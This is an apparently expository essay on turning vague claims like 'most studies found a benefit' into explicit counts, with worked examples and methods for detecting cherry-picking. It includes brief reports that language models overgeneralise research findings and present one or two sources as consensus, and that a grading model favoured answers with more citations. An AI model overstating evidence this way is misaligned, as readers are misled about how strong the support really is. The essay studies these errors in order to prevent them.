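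The best-known figure from the study is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) for generalised conclusions in models' summaries compared with human ones. It compares the 600 article summaries, which only three of the ten models wrote, with 100 summaries of the same articles by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain such conclusions, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the human rate.

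A generalised conclusion may be true. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had used the broader wording, not whether the evidence justified it. Somebody who asks for a summary of a cautious paper and gets a confident one has a reason to complain, even if the confident version turns out to be true.

### How widely people and models read generics

Dropping the quantifier matters partly because readers interpret generics differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each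 conclusion applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people").

Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. The study's hypothesis was that laypeople would give the highest ratings. People with graduate degrees in other subjects didn't differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the field explains the experts' lower ratings, though these groups were small.

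A biomedical researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may therefore expect a narrower reading than most of her audience will give it. She also can't rely on a model to add the missing limits when it summarises her paper. However, the differences were modest on a five-point scale, and Peters and colleagues stress that a model's ratings show a pattern in its responses, not a belief. The experiment didn't include quantified versions such as "most people benefit from statins", so it doesn't show how much broader a generic sounds than "most".

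The participants then chose the best way to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who answered, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time. DeepSeek was closer to the people and chose "this study suggests" in 56% of its responses, so not all models prefer generics.

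Cautious wording need not reduce trust in the writer. Across all the groups, past-tense conclusions seemed slightly more credible than generics, although hedged ones seemed less credible. A statement such as "11 of 20 trials found a benefit" is already in the past tense.

### Whether a second model notices the stronger wording

Wang and colleagues built ForceBench to measure whether one model can catch another's overstatement of a result. A judge sees a cited passage, a claim that the passage warrants and a slightly stronger claim. The stronger claim might turn an association into a cause, "may" into "will", or a result about one group of patients into a result about all of them. In one example, a source gives the number of people each Ebola patient infects as 1.5 to 2.0, and an answer cites it for a figure of 2.0.

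Four models each judged 198 pairs of wordings. When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to prefer the warranted wording in 47.2% of comparisons. When asked about the strength of the claim, they failed in 24.5%. When the instructions included irrelevant criteria instead, the models failed in 50.9%, so the improvement came from the question about strength and not from longer instructions.

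Ties, refusals and unreadable answers all counted as failures. A judge that labelled both versions "fully supported" failed, even though it never preferred the stronger one. This standard is strict but sensible, because a verifier that passes both versions doesn't guard against overstatement. Measuring how many words the claim shared with the passage gave a failure rate of 32.8%, lower than the models' rate with the ordinary instructions.

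Because Wang and colleagues chose the pairs to be difficult, these percentages don't estimate how often judges go wrong on ordinary citations. They also left out claims that combine several sources, so the test can't show whether a judge would object to "most trials" when the count was nine of 20. None of these experiments took sentences such as "most studies found a benefit" from AI research reports and recounted the sources. The counting scores and the odds ratio of 4.85 therefore don't give the error rate for such sentences.

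### Summaries built on counts

Researchers who work on summarising product reviews have long had to deal with proportions, because a shopper wants to know what most customers thought. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, scores a summary by how many reviews support each of its sentences. For a sentence $y$ and reviews $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the basic score is

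$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(x_i, y)$$

where $C$ is 1 if a language model judges that the review implies the sentence, and 0 otherwise. This is a plain proportion with the review as the unit and $C$ as the support rule. Malon sets the score to zero for a sentence that repeats an earlier one, or for one that follows trivially from having bought the product, such as "it is a shoe". He then averages the scores over the summary.

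On products with eight reviews each, summaries written by people scored between 0.22 and 0.24, or about two supporting reviews per sentence. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.18 to 0.19, and four automatic systems of the time scored 0.18 to 0.20. A program that picked sentences to raise the score reached 0.47, or nearly four supporting reviews per sentence. The people had evidently not chosen the most widespread opinions, even with only eight reviews to remember. These figures are rough, because the automatic judgement of support had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) of about 80%.

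A verifier that uses this method must first remove the quantifier from the claim. No single review can imply that "most customers found the shoes narrow", so testing that sentence against each review would give a score of zero however many customers complained. The verifier should instead test "the shoes are narrow" against each review, then compare the share of reviews that agree with its threshold for "most". The same applies to "most trials found a benefit".

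Malon's score is calculated after the model has chosen which opinions to include and written the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, describe a system that makes this choice before any writing starts. It reads film reviews and records whether each critic was positive or negative about the plot, the performances and five other aspects. A formula then finds the overall description that disagrees as little as possible with the critics taken together. A language model then turns that description into prose but doesn't choose which opinions to include.

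Aghaebe and colleagues report that some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well when they had to combine the reviews and write the summary in one step, but others did much worse. When the reviews had been combined beforehand, weaker models came close to the stronger ones at representing disagreement. The study used film reviews, and a critic's opinion of a plot is simpler to record than a trial's result.

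This design can still lose the count before the summary is written. Suppose the formula simply adds up the disagreements, and 11 of 20 critics liked the plot. Calling the plot good disagrees with nine critics and calling it bad disagrees with 11, so the formula gives "good". The result is the same if 19 of 20 liked it. The writing model then receives only a verdict such as "positive", "negative" or "mixed" for each aspect, so it has no way to distinguish a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

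Passing on the numbers would avoid this. Aghaebe and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which a model first extracts the frequency of each opinion and then uses those frequencies to write the summary. It helped larger models cover minority opinions, but smaller ones had trouble extracting the frequencies. A program could supply them instead, so that the model writing the summary would only have to copy a figure such as "11 of 20".

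## Rewriting a claim so that its truth condition is explicit

A reader who wants to verify the sentence "11 of 20 trials found a benefit" has a number to check, but still has to guess which 20 trials the writer included and what counted as a benefit. An explicit claim states its denominator, unit, rule for what counts as support, weights, and threshold or count, so two people with the same studies should agree on whether it is true.

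A writer can turn a vague sentence into an explicit one in seven steps:

1. Mark the quantifier. It may be an adverb ("typically") or part of a phrase such as "studies agree". If the sentence is a generic, note that it has no quantifier.
2. Decide whether the claim is about the literature or the world. A claim about the world needs a pooled estimate or a measured rate, not just a count of studies.
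3. Name the denominator and the date of the search. Record how many eligible items the proportion leaves out, and why.
4. Fix the unit, the support rule and the weights in words that a stranger could apply. "Found a benefit" is too loose, but "had a lower average pain score than the placebo group at 12 weeks" will do.
5. Count. Code every item as yes, no or unclear, and keep a separate total for the unclear ones.
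6. Write the sentence, starting from the count and not from the old wording.
7. Attach the list of items, each with its code and the passage or table that justifies it.

The writer sets the rules before counting so that the results can't influence them. If she has to change a rule halfway through, perhaps because three trials measured the outcome in a way she hadn't foreseen, she should record the change and recode the items she has already finished.

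The sixth step guards against the common mistake of only adding a number to the old sentence. "Light therapy improves sleep (9 of 14 trials)" still claims that light therapy works, and the number in brackets doesn't establish that.

### A model sentence and its record

McKenzie and Brennan wrote a sample write-up for the least informative version of the invented midwife-care data, as a model for reviewers. Its "10 of 12 studies favouring the intervention", reported with a confidence interval, is far better than "most studies". It also refers readers to a table of the available effect estimates.

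Someone who read the sentence outside the review still wouldn't know the search date, or that the review had 15 trials, three of which gave no direction. She might take "favouring" to mean "significantly favouring", although the reviewers looked only at direction. Some trials measured many kinds of satisfaction, and the sentence doesn't mention that the reviewers chose one outcome from each.

She also would not know whose satisfaction the trials measured. Three of the ten favourable results come from trials that measured the birth partner's satisfaction. Of the nine trials that measured the women's own satisfaction and reported a direction, seven favoured midwife-led care.

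The write-up also opens with the statement that there was evidence that midwife-led care "had an effect on satisfaction". This is a claim about the effect of the care, but the count that follows is about trials.

In a real review, the methods section would fill most of these gaps, but a research agent that copies the sentence into its own report leaves the methods section behind. A version that can travel alone might read:

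"Of 15 randomised trials of midwife-led care, 12 reported which group was more satisfied. The midwife-led group was more satisfied in ten of those 12 (women in seven trials, birth partners in three). This count uses one outcome per trial and ignores statistical significance."

The record that goes with it has one field for each choice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | The literature |
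| Threshold or count | Count: 10 of 12 |
| Denominator | Eligible randomised trials with a reported direction (12 of 15) |
| Search date | Not stated |
| Unit | One trial, with one satisfaction outcome chosen by a rule fixed in advance |
| Support rule | More satisfaction under midwife-led care, whatever the size or P value |
| Weights | Equal |
| Coded yes | Barry 2005, Biro 2000, Finn 1997, Flint 1989, Johns 2004, Kidman 2007, Mac Vicar 1993, Turnbull 1996, Waldenstrom 2001, Zhang 2011 |
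| Coded no | Frances 2000, Harvey 1996 |
| Coded unclear | Crowe 2010, Parr 2002, Rowley 1995 |

A full record would also give the page or table that supports each code. Even this short record makes a missing search date easier to notice than the sentence does, because the table has a row for it. A reader with a copy of Parr 2002 can also see at once that it might settle one of the unclear cases.

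### How much of this reviewers already report

*Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) already gives reviewers of health research a checklist that covers most of these fields. The checklist is for reviews that don't pool effect sizes, which the paper estimates make up 32% of health-related reviews of interventions. Many of these reviews describe their method only as "narrative synthesis", and readers often can't trace the conclusions back to the results of individual studies.

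The checklist has nine items. In item 1, reviewers report how and why they grouped the studies, and whether they changed the groups after writing the protocol. In item 2, they report the common measure they used across studies, which for a count is usually the direction of effect. They describe and justify the synthesis method in item 3, and give any criteria for relying on some studies more than others in item 4. Together, these four items cover most of the denominator, the support rule and the weights.

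Under item 8, reviewers have to show which studies contribute to each finding and describe the finding in language that fits the question the method can answer. A count of directions can only answer whether there is any evidence of an effect, so "Ten of 12 trials favoured midwife-led care" is suitable but "midwife-led care greatly improves satisfaction" is not. Under item 9, they should report the method's limitations and how these affect the conclusions.

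No SWiM item covers the meaning of a word such as "most". SWiM omits the search date too, but Campbell and colleagues intend reviewers to use it with PRISMA, the general reporting checklist for systematic reviews. Cumpston and colleagues also require the date of the last search in both the methods and the abstract of a Cochrane review.

SWiM is based more on expert agreement than on tests with readers. Campbell and colleagues surveyed methodologists and reviewers in three rounds, with 44, 37 and 32 replies, and then asked eight reviewers to try the checklist to see whether it was easy to use. They did not test whether readers could check the resulting claims.

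### Three sentences before and after

The table applies the procedure to three vague sentences. All the studies and figures in it are fictitious.

| Before | After | Finding that would make the new version false |
|---|---|---|
| Most trials find that light therapy improves sleep. | A search on 1 March 2026 found 18 randomised trials of light therapy for insomnia. Fourteen reported sleep quality at four weeks, and nine of those 14 found a better average score with light therapy. | One of the nine had an average score that was no better with light therapy |
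| Home batteries rarely catch fire. | Of the 40,000 home batteries on the national register throughout 2025, fire services recorded six as the source of a fire that year. | Fire services recorded a seventh |
| Studies consistently show that smaller classes raise reading scores. | A search on 10 January 2026 found eight randomised trials of smaller classes. Seven found higher average reading scores in the smaller classes. The eight differences ranged from 1 point lower to 9 points higher on a 100-point test. | A second trial found no higher average, or one of the differences lies outside the range |

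The first rewrite is easier to refute than the original. If one of the nine trials was miscoded, "nine of those 14" is false, but eight of 14 is still a majority. There is no longer a majority only if at least two of the nine were miscoded. A verifier should give one verdict on the count and another on the majority. If she reports only that the claim is false, a reader may conclude that most trials found no benefit.

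A trial published in April 2026 can't prove the new sentence false, because it came out after the search date. It may make the sentence out of date, which needs a different fix. The original sentence has no date, so a verifier couldn't tell whether it was false or out of date.

The new version of the battery sentence covers a single year, not a battery's lifetime, and identifies the records behind the count. It also has a limit that was hidden in the old version, because a fire isn't counted if the owner puts it out with an extinguisher and never calls anyone. The true number of fires could therefore be higher than the six recorded.

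Six fires in a year among 40,000 batteries is a rate of 1.5 per 10,000. A writer who wants to use this rate to predict later years should also state its uncertainty. If fires occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 3.3 per 10,000.

She could also replace the count with a threshold, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the registered batteries caused a recorded fire in 2025". Forty recorded fires would make that false. The threshold is better when the records are patchy, because a few missing reports won't make it false, but the count is more informative when the records are complete.

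The new version of the class-size claim gives both the share of trials that agree and the range of their results, because "consistently" could refer to either. If a second trial had found no gain, six of the eight would still be in favour, which is exactly 75% and would meet some published cut-offs for "consistent" but not others. The range shows a head teacher that smaller classes might gain her school nine points or nothing, which she could not learn from a cut-off.

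### When nobody counted

Counting takes time, and often the writer has read a few papers and has no idea how many others exist. She can then name what she has: "Two trials, Okafor 2022 and Lind 2024, found better sleep with light therapy." If names would be out of place, she can write "at least two trials found better sleep". With $A$ for the set of trials and $B$ for the things that found better sleep, this is true when

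$$|A \cap B| \geq 2$$

The condition has no denominator, so finding two such trials is enough to verify the sentence, and no number of further trials can make it false.

"Okafor 2022 and Lind 2024 found better sleep" would still be true if 50 other trials had found no improvement. A writer who knows of contrary results should therefore name those as well: "Okafor 2022 and Lind 2024 found better sleep, but Maas 2023 did not." An agent that logged the trials it opened doesn't need to fall back on naming them, because it can give a count. If it opened six trials and two found better sleep, it can write "two of the six trials opened for this summary".

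"Studies show" and "researchers agree" are poor substitutes for a stated proportion, because they suggest a count that nobody made. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, chatbots often present the views of one or two sources as widely held, or mention several "scholars" and cite one. The guide is an advice page by volunteer editors, not a Wikipedia policy, and it gives examples of the fault without measuring how often it occurs.

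A general disclaimer about thin sources doesn't help either. Naming the sources, as in "Okafor 2022 and Lind 2024", is shorter than most such disclaimers and tells the reader where to look. As of October 2026, Wikipedia's guide also lists disclaimers about the availability of sources among the most common signs of newly AI-generated text.

Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources requires an editor who writes that all or most scholars hold a view to cite a source that directly states this. Without such a source, the editor has to attribute the view to the particular people who hold it. This rule prevents editors from inferring a consensus from whatever papers they have read.

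Citing a source for the claim suits an encyclopedia, whose editors may not publish original research, better than a research agent, whose job is to combine sources. It also works only as well as the cited source. If a review article contains the phrase "most experts agree" but no count, citing it still leaves the reader without the denominator.

A more recent rule comes from a prompt that a language model wrote. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent answers questions and another grades the answers. After each round, a third agent revises the instructions of one of the two. For questions about company finances, the answering agent started with no instructions and ended with several pages, including a rule headed "Count corroboration honestly".

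Under this rule, the agent may call a figure "corroborated" or "confirmed by multiple sources" only if it retrieved the text of at least two pages that show the figure, and it must name each page. If only one retrieved page shows the figure, the agent should write "confirmed in one retrieved source". Titles in search results and pages that failed to load don't count. Another rule bans blanket assurances such as "all figures are confirmed" unless the agent has found every important figure in retrieved text.

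The rule defines "corroborated" almost completely. At least two pages must show the figure in their retrieved text. Its weakness is that it counts pages separately even when their text has the same origin. The same prompt recommends newswires that carry a company's press release, because agents can read them more easily than official filings. An agent could find a revenue figure in a press release on the company's site and again in the newswire copy, and call it corroborated, although the company wrote both texts. Counting origins instead of pages would prevent this.

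The agent scored 96.5 out of 100 on held-out questions with all its learned instructions and 92.8 with none, as graded by a language model. Gao and colleagues didn't test the corroboration rule separately, so its effect, if any, is unknown.

### Clutter, false precision and effect size

Explicit claims are longer. The original sentence about light therapy has eight words and the new version has 35, so a report with 30 such claims would grow by about 800 words. Many readers would skip the added words and miss the choices they explain.

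If several claims rest on the same choices, the writer can remove much of the extra length by stating those choices once, near the beginning of the report. For example, the counts might cover randomised trials found by a search on 1 March 2026, with one outcome per trial, equal weights and support judged by direction alone. The sentence then shrinks to 12 words: "Nine of the 14 trials that reported sleep quality favoured light therapy." The writer mentions a choice again only where it differs.

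The records can go in an appendix or behind a link. Cochrane makes room for such material by excluding tables and supplementary files from its 12,000-word limit on the main text of a review.

People copy sentences out of reports, and some readers never see the rest. Cumpston and colleagues point out that a reader may only be able to get the abstract, so they want it to make sense alone and to give the number of studies and participants for each outcome. The summary at the top of an AI-written report should also make sense alone, so the count and the denominator should stay in the sentence even when everything else moves to the appendix.

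More detail can also impress readers without informing them. Gao and colleagues tested their grading agent on 78 pairs of answers about finance in which the worse answer always had more citations. The agent's scores matched the reference preference 67.9% of the time before training and 75.0% after, with ties counted as half. A list of codes could mislead a grader or a person in much the same way. The list makes a claim checkable, but someone still has to open a few of the studies and see whether the codes are right.

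Another complaint is that small counts look more exact than they are. Recoding one trial out of 14 moves the share by seven percentage points, so reporting nine of them as "64.3% of trials" would be too precise. For fewer than about 20 items, the plain count is enough, because readers can see that the total is small. If two coders disagree about a trial, the writer can put "eight or nine of the 14".

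The complaint has more force when the writer wants to draw a conclusion about trials in general, because "nine of those 14" is an exact description of those 14 trials only. A confidence interval helps if the 14 are something like a fair sample. Writing "most" doesn't solve the problem, since it rests on the same 14 trials and doesn't show how few there are.

The most serious objection is that a count distracts readers from the size of the effect. Suppose the median difference in the 14 trials was half a point on a 21-point sleep scale, and patients don't notice differences smaller than three points. "Nine of those 14 found a better average score" would be true, and it would encourage people to buy lamps whose effect they can't feel. The original sentence has the same fault, but readers may trust a number more than a vague word.

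The remedy is to state the size of the effect next to the count. Cumpston and colleagues also ask reviewers to state the smallest difference that matters, if anyone has established it. The light therapy sentence could continue: "The median improvement was half a point on a 21-point scale, and the smallest improvement patients notice is about three points."

Sometimes only a few trials report the size of the effect, and they may not be typical. In the midwife-care data behind "10 of 12", only five trials give an effect estimate with a measure of precision. All five favour midwife-led care, and four of them are at high risk of bias. Printing those estimates beside the count, as McKenzie and Brennan advise, would therefore make midwife-led care look better than the evidence justifies unless the writer also said how many trials they came from and how reliable those trials were.

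### Keeping the vague word beside the count

A reader skimming 30 claims may still want a word that roughly summarizes each finding. Cochrane lets reviewers use "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low-certainty evidence, as long as they explain their wording. Words for quantities could work the same way, if the same sentence gives the count and even a hostile reader would agree that the word fits it.

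A workable test for "most" is whether the share reaches two thirds even when every unclear item counts against the claim. Two thirds is a convention, chosen because it exceeds the 62% average threshold of the stricter group of readers in the experiments on "most". People typically use the word for about 80%, though, so the count has to stay beside it. Of the 12 midwife-care trials with a known direction, ten support the claim. Counting all 15 trials makes the share exactly two thirds, so "most" just passes. For light therapy, nine of 14 becomes nine of 18, so "most" fails and the writer should give the count alone.

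"Rarely" needs a rate beside it, with the unit and the period, as in "rarely (six of 40,000 batteries in 2025)". Side effects of medicines may be an exception. A word may weaken the effect of the number beside it, so the number alone is safer there.

"Consistently" should meet the strictest test. It can stay if every study finds an effect in the same direction and a reader would make the same decision at either end of the range. The class-size trials meet neither condition, because their results range from a loss of one point to a gain of nine, and a school that would pay for the gain would not pay for the loss.

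The count is more likely to survive later editing in "Ten of the 12 trials favoured midwife-led care" than in "most trials (10 of 12) favoured midwife-led care". A person or model shortening the second version can delete the brackets and still have a grammatical sentence.

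## Writing the claim as a query and varying its choices

The record that goes with an explicit claim contains everything a program needs to check it. Suppose a reviewer has a table with one row per reported result. The program for "most trials favoured midwife-led care" is then six lines long:

```
eligible = results where design is "randomised" and outcome is "satisfaction"
trials   = one result per trial, chosen by the rule fixed in advance
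counted  = trials where the direction is known
support  = counted where the direction favours midwife-led care
share    = total weight of support / total weight of counted
verdict  = share > 0.5
```

Database programmers call an instruction like this a query. With the Scenario 4 data and equal weights, it counts 12 trials, finds 10 in favour and returns "true". To try a different denominator, unit, support rule, set of weights or threshold, the reviewer edits one line and runs the query again. The answer still depends on somebody filling in the table correctly.

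### Finding the query behind a sentence

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a program that works out which query a sentence expresses. One of the test articles summarises a table of suspensions in American football and states that one lifetime ban was for gambling. In the table, a lifetime ban appears only as "indef" in a column for the number of games.

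AggChecker translates a claim into many candidate queries, runs them, and rates those whose result matches the number in the article as more likely to be correct. Counting all suspensions for gambling gives five, while counting only the indefinite ones gives one. The article's number is one, so the second query is rated as more likely.

Jo and colleagues tested the program on 53 articles containing 392 claims. Without human help, it flagged 70.8% of the erroneous claims, but only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were wrong. It did better when people used it to help them check claims. Eight people worked six times as fast with it, on average, as when they wrote their own queries, and they found all three errors in the six articles they checked.

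Choosing the query whose result matches the claim works for "one", because few of the likely queries return exactly one. It would work badly for "most", because any query that returns a share above one half matches. A checker that prefers matching queries would therefore tend to pick a denominator that makes the claim true.

Some newer systems skip the query and give a language model the claim and a passage of evidence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to label the claim true or false. *NumPert* (2025) tested this approach by altering the numbers in claims and found all the models highly vulnerable to the changes. In one example, $5,000,000 became fifty million, and the model still labeled the claim true. A program that compares two numbers doesn't make this mistake, but it needs the evidence in a table.

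### Changing the query to test the claim

A claim can match the data and still depend on a convenient choice. Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Computational Fact-Checking*, look for such choices by varying the query. Their main example is Rudy Giuliani's statement in a 2007 debate that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. Comparing 1996–2001 with 1990–1995 supports this figure. But Giuliani took office in 1994, and the growth in adoptions began to slow in 1998. Comparing the start and end of his time in office gives an increase of only 17%.

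Wu and colleagues vary the length of the two periods, the gap between them and the final year. They give each alternative $p$ two scores. The first, its relative strength, is

$$SR(p) = \frac{r_p}{r_0} - 1$$

where $r_0$ is the ratio in the original claim (1.665) and $r_p$ is the ratio under the alternative. For the 17% increase, this is 1.17/1.665 − 1, or about −0.30, and the minus sign means that the alternative weakens the claim.

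The second score, $SP(p)$, measures how sensible the alternative is. Periods and gaps of four or eight years score higher because New York's mayors serve four-year terms, and alternatives far from the original choice score lower. The scores add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities that a fact-checker picking at random would try each alternative. The robustness of the claim is then

$$\exp\left(-\sum_p SP(p)\,\big(\min(0, SR(p))\big)^2\right)$$

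A value of 1 means that no alternative weakens the claim. Lower values are harder to interpret. If every alternative showed that adoptions had not risen at all, each strength would be about −0.40 and the robustness would still be 0.85, even though none of the alternatives would support Giuliani's point.

For "most", it is more useful to know how often the verdict stays the same. Asudeh, Wu and colleagues, in *Perturbation-based Detection and Resolution of Cherry-picking*, measure this directly:

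$$\frac{\text{number of valid alternatives that give the same outcome}}{\text{number of valid alternatives}}$$

They treat a low value as a sign of cherry-picking, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

### Subgroups that go the other way

A claim can also mislead by covering too broad a group. In March 2020, Bernie Sanders said he had won "people of color" in California "big time". He had won the group as a whole but lost African-Americans to Joe Biden by 20 points. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* (Lin, Youngmann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a score for how well a general statement represents the subgroups it covers.

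They explain the score with a table of eight technology workers. Those under 35 earn 52,500 on average and those over 35 earn 21,250, so "younger people earn more" is true overall. It is also true among developers, but among designers and database administrators, the older workers earn more.

To calculate the score, Lin and colleagues divide the people by gender, by role and by both. The weight of each subgroup is its share of all the people. Its support is the share of comparisons between younger and older people that agree with the statement, calculated once with two age bands and once with four. With $g$ for a subgroup and $a$ for a set of age bands, the score is

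$$\frac{\sum_g \text{weight}(g) \sum_a \text{support}(g,a)}{\sum_g \sum_a \text{weight}(g)}$$

The whole group counts as one of the subgroups. Lin and colleagues get 0.672. (Two of their support values don't match the salaries in the table. With four age bands, the salaries give 1 for men and 0.5 for women, instead of 0.5 and 0.75, which raises the score to 0.69.)

They also scored two statements about a survey of programmers. "More front-end developers are under 35 than over 35" scored 0.91, and the same statement about engineering managers scored 0.58. The first had more counterexamples, 42 compared with 33, but they were mostly in narrow subgroups, such as East Asian developers with a professional degree. The second failed in broad subgroups, including managers who had been to graduate school.

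The same check works for trials. Eight of the 15 midwife-care trials have an odds ratio of at least 1.25, so "most trials found at least a modest benefit" is true if 1.25 is the minimum for a modest benefit. All eight come from the ten trials with some concerns or a high risk of bias, and none from the five at low risk.

### Twenty versions of the midwife-care claim

The grid below applies four support rules to five sets of midwife-care trials, using the fuller data. Each trial counts equally, and a tick means that more than half of the trials in a set support the claim under that rule.

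| Trials counted | Odds ratio above 1 | Odds ratio at least 1.25 | In favour, P under 0.10 | In favour, P under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 12 of 15 ✓ | 8 of 15 ✓ | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| The 12 with a direction in Scenario 4 | 10 of 12 ✓ | 7 of 12 ✓ | 7 of 12 ✓ | 4 of 12 |
| The 12 that asked the women themselves | 9 of 12 ✓ | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| The 11 not at high risk of bias | 8 of 11 ✓ | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
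| The five at low risk of bias | 4 of 5 ✓ | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

"Most trials found a benefit" is true in eight of the 20 cells. *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019) defines "duplicity" as the number of alternatives with a stronger result than the original claim. For "10 of 12" the duplicity is zero, because no other cell has a higher share. The reviewers in Scenario 4 had little to count except directions of effect, though the zero alone might suggest cherry-picking.

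The measure that Asudeh and colleagues propose gives 8/20, or 40%. But this figure also depends on the choice of denominator. Two of the columns use statistical significance, a rule that McKenzie and Brennan call unacceptable, and leaving them out raises the figure to 7/10, or 70%. A writer who reported either figure would have to justify her list of alternatives.

Every cell in the first column has a tick, so the choice among these five sets of trials doesn't matter if the claim is only about direction. If the claim also requires a minimum effect size, the verdict depends on which set is chosen. The writer can therefore leave the set of trials vague, at least for the word "most", but has to state the support rule, as in "Most trials had a result in favour of midwife-led care, however small."

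### When an unqualified "most" is safe

The grid suggests that an unqualified "most" is safe only if it is true under every combination of denominator, unit, support rule, weights and threshold that a reader could reasonably have in mind. Otherwise, the writer has to state the choices that affect whether it is true.

Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness, treats words such as "tall" in a similar way. The line between tall and not tall can acceptably be drawn at many heights, and no single one is exactly right. According to the theory, "Tom is tall" is true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

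"Most trials found a benefit" would be neither true nor false for the midwife-care trials. "Most of the trials were positive" would also be neither for the 105 antidepressant trials, of which 53 were positive, if the acceptable thresholds for "most" run from one half to two thirds. A verifier can use "neither true nor false" as a third verdict when she and a colleague disagree only about the threshold.

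The comparison is limited because someone who calls Tom tall usually has no exact height in mind, so "neither" may be the final verdict. A person who writes "most trials" after counting them has used a particular set of trials and a particular support rule, and can state both. If a claim in a summary of evidence gets the verdict "neither", it should therefore go back to its writer to specify them.

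### Who decides what is reasonable

All three methods for detecting cherry-picking leave this decision to people. Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure raises the question of which alternatives are valid. Wu and colleagues chose the numbers in their sensibility score by hand and found them adequate in their experiments. Lin and colleagues let users choose the attributes that define the subgroups but also offer a default.

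An opponent can abuse the freedom to vary a query's choices by insisting on an alternative under which almost no claim would hold, as some critics of the 97% figure for climate research did. One test of such an alternative is to apply it to the opposite claim. The critics' strict rule for what counts as support fails this test because it leaves hardly any abstracts on either side.

Dividing by all the abstracts is harder to dismiss when the ordinary rule decides which abstracts count as support. The claim "most abstracts on global warming that take a position endorse human causation" is therefore safe, but only with the words "that take a position".

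A writer can also abuse this freedom by listing only the alternatives that suit her. Software could help her do this. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes a search for the most natural subset of the data that supports a given claim. The search is useful for learning where a claim holds, but a campaigner could publish the subset as though it had been the obvious choice.

The best protection is to settle the list of alternatives before seeing the results, and to give a reason for each exclusion that would still apply if the results had gone the other way. Publishing the table and the query also helps, because a reader who disagrees with the list can add a row to the grid.

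A more serious objection is that the rule would reject true claims. Suppose a treatment works, and each trial has an 80% chance of favouring it. A set of five trials then has a 94% chance of a favourable majority. But if a critic proposes ten sets of five with no trials in common, the chance that all ten have a favourable majority is only 55%. Real alternatives share many trials, so the problem is usually smaller, but almost any claim will fail under at least one alternative if the critic proposes enough of them.

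Ignoring very small sets removes much of this risk. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that the preference of an imaginary minority of ten voters would hardly affect Sanders's claim. If a claim fails the rule, the writer only has to add a qualification. "Most trials had a result in favour of midwife-led care, however small" has 12 words and is true in every row of the grid.

Passing the rule doesn't make a claim fair, however. A television advertisement in 2010 said that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman, had voted with Republican leaders 65% of the time. This was his rate of agreement with the Republican leader John Boehner that year. Counting all votes since 2007 lowers the rate to 56%, which is still "most of the time". But Wu and colleagues point out that the Democratic whip, Jim Clyburn, whose job was to keep his party voting together, had voted with Boehner 44% of the time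 over the same period, because many votes in Congress are uncontroversial. Varying the denominator of Marshall's own record would not have shown this.

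## Checking the proportion without reading every source

Suppose a report states that most of the 3,000 studies on an attached list support its conclusion. At ten minutes per study, a verifier would need 500 hours to check them all. A list of 12 studies would take her two hours, so she should read them all. With a long list, she can read a random sample instead. The number of studies she has to read depends far more on the size of the majority than on the length of the list.

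### How election audits test a majority

Election officials have the same problem with paper ballots. Machines count the votes, and officials have to check the reported winner without recounting millions of ballots by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a way to do this with a random sample. The risk limit is the largest chance that the auditors will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, a wrong result has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects it.

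The auditors start from a ballot manifest, which lists where the ballots are stored, how many are in each batch and how many there are in total, such as 71,026 ballots in 350 batches. The total is an explicit denominator, and the manifest lets the auditors number every ballot and draw any of them with equal probability. A list with one row per study lets a verifier number and draw studies in the same way. The auditors also fix the rules for interpreting ballots before they start, just as a verifier needs a support rule before she opens the first study.

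For a candidate whose reported share $s$ is over 50%, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a small allowance $t$, such as one percentage point, that leaves $s-t$ above 50%. Set a running score $T$ to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from the whole manifest, and return it afterwards.
3. If the ballot has no valid vote, ignore it and draw again.
4. If the vote is for the reported winner, multiply $T$ by $2(s-t)$.
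5. If the vote is for anybody else, multiply $T$ by $2(1-(s-t))$.
6. If $T$ is above 9.9, stop and accept the result. If $T$ is below 0.011, count every ballot by hand. Otherwise, draw again.

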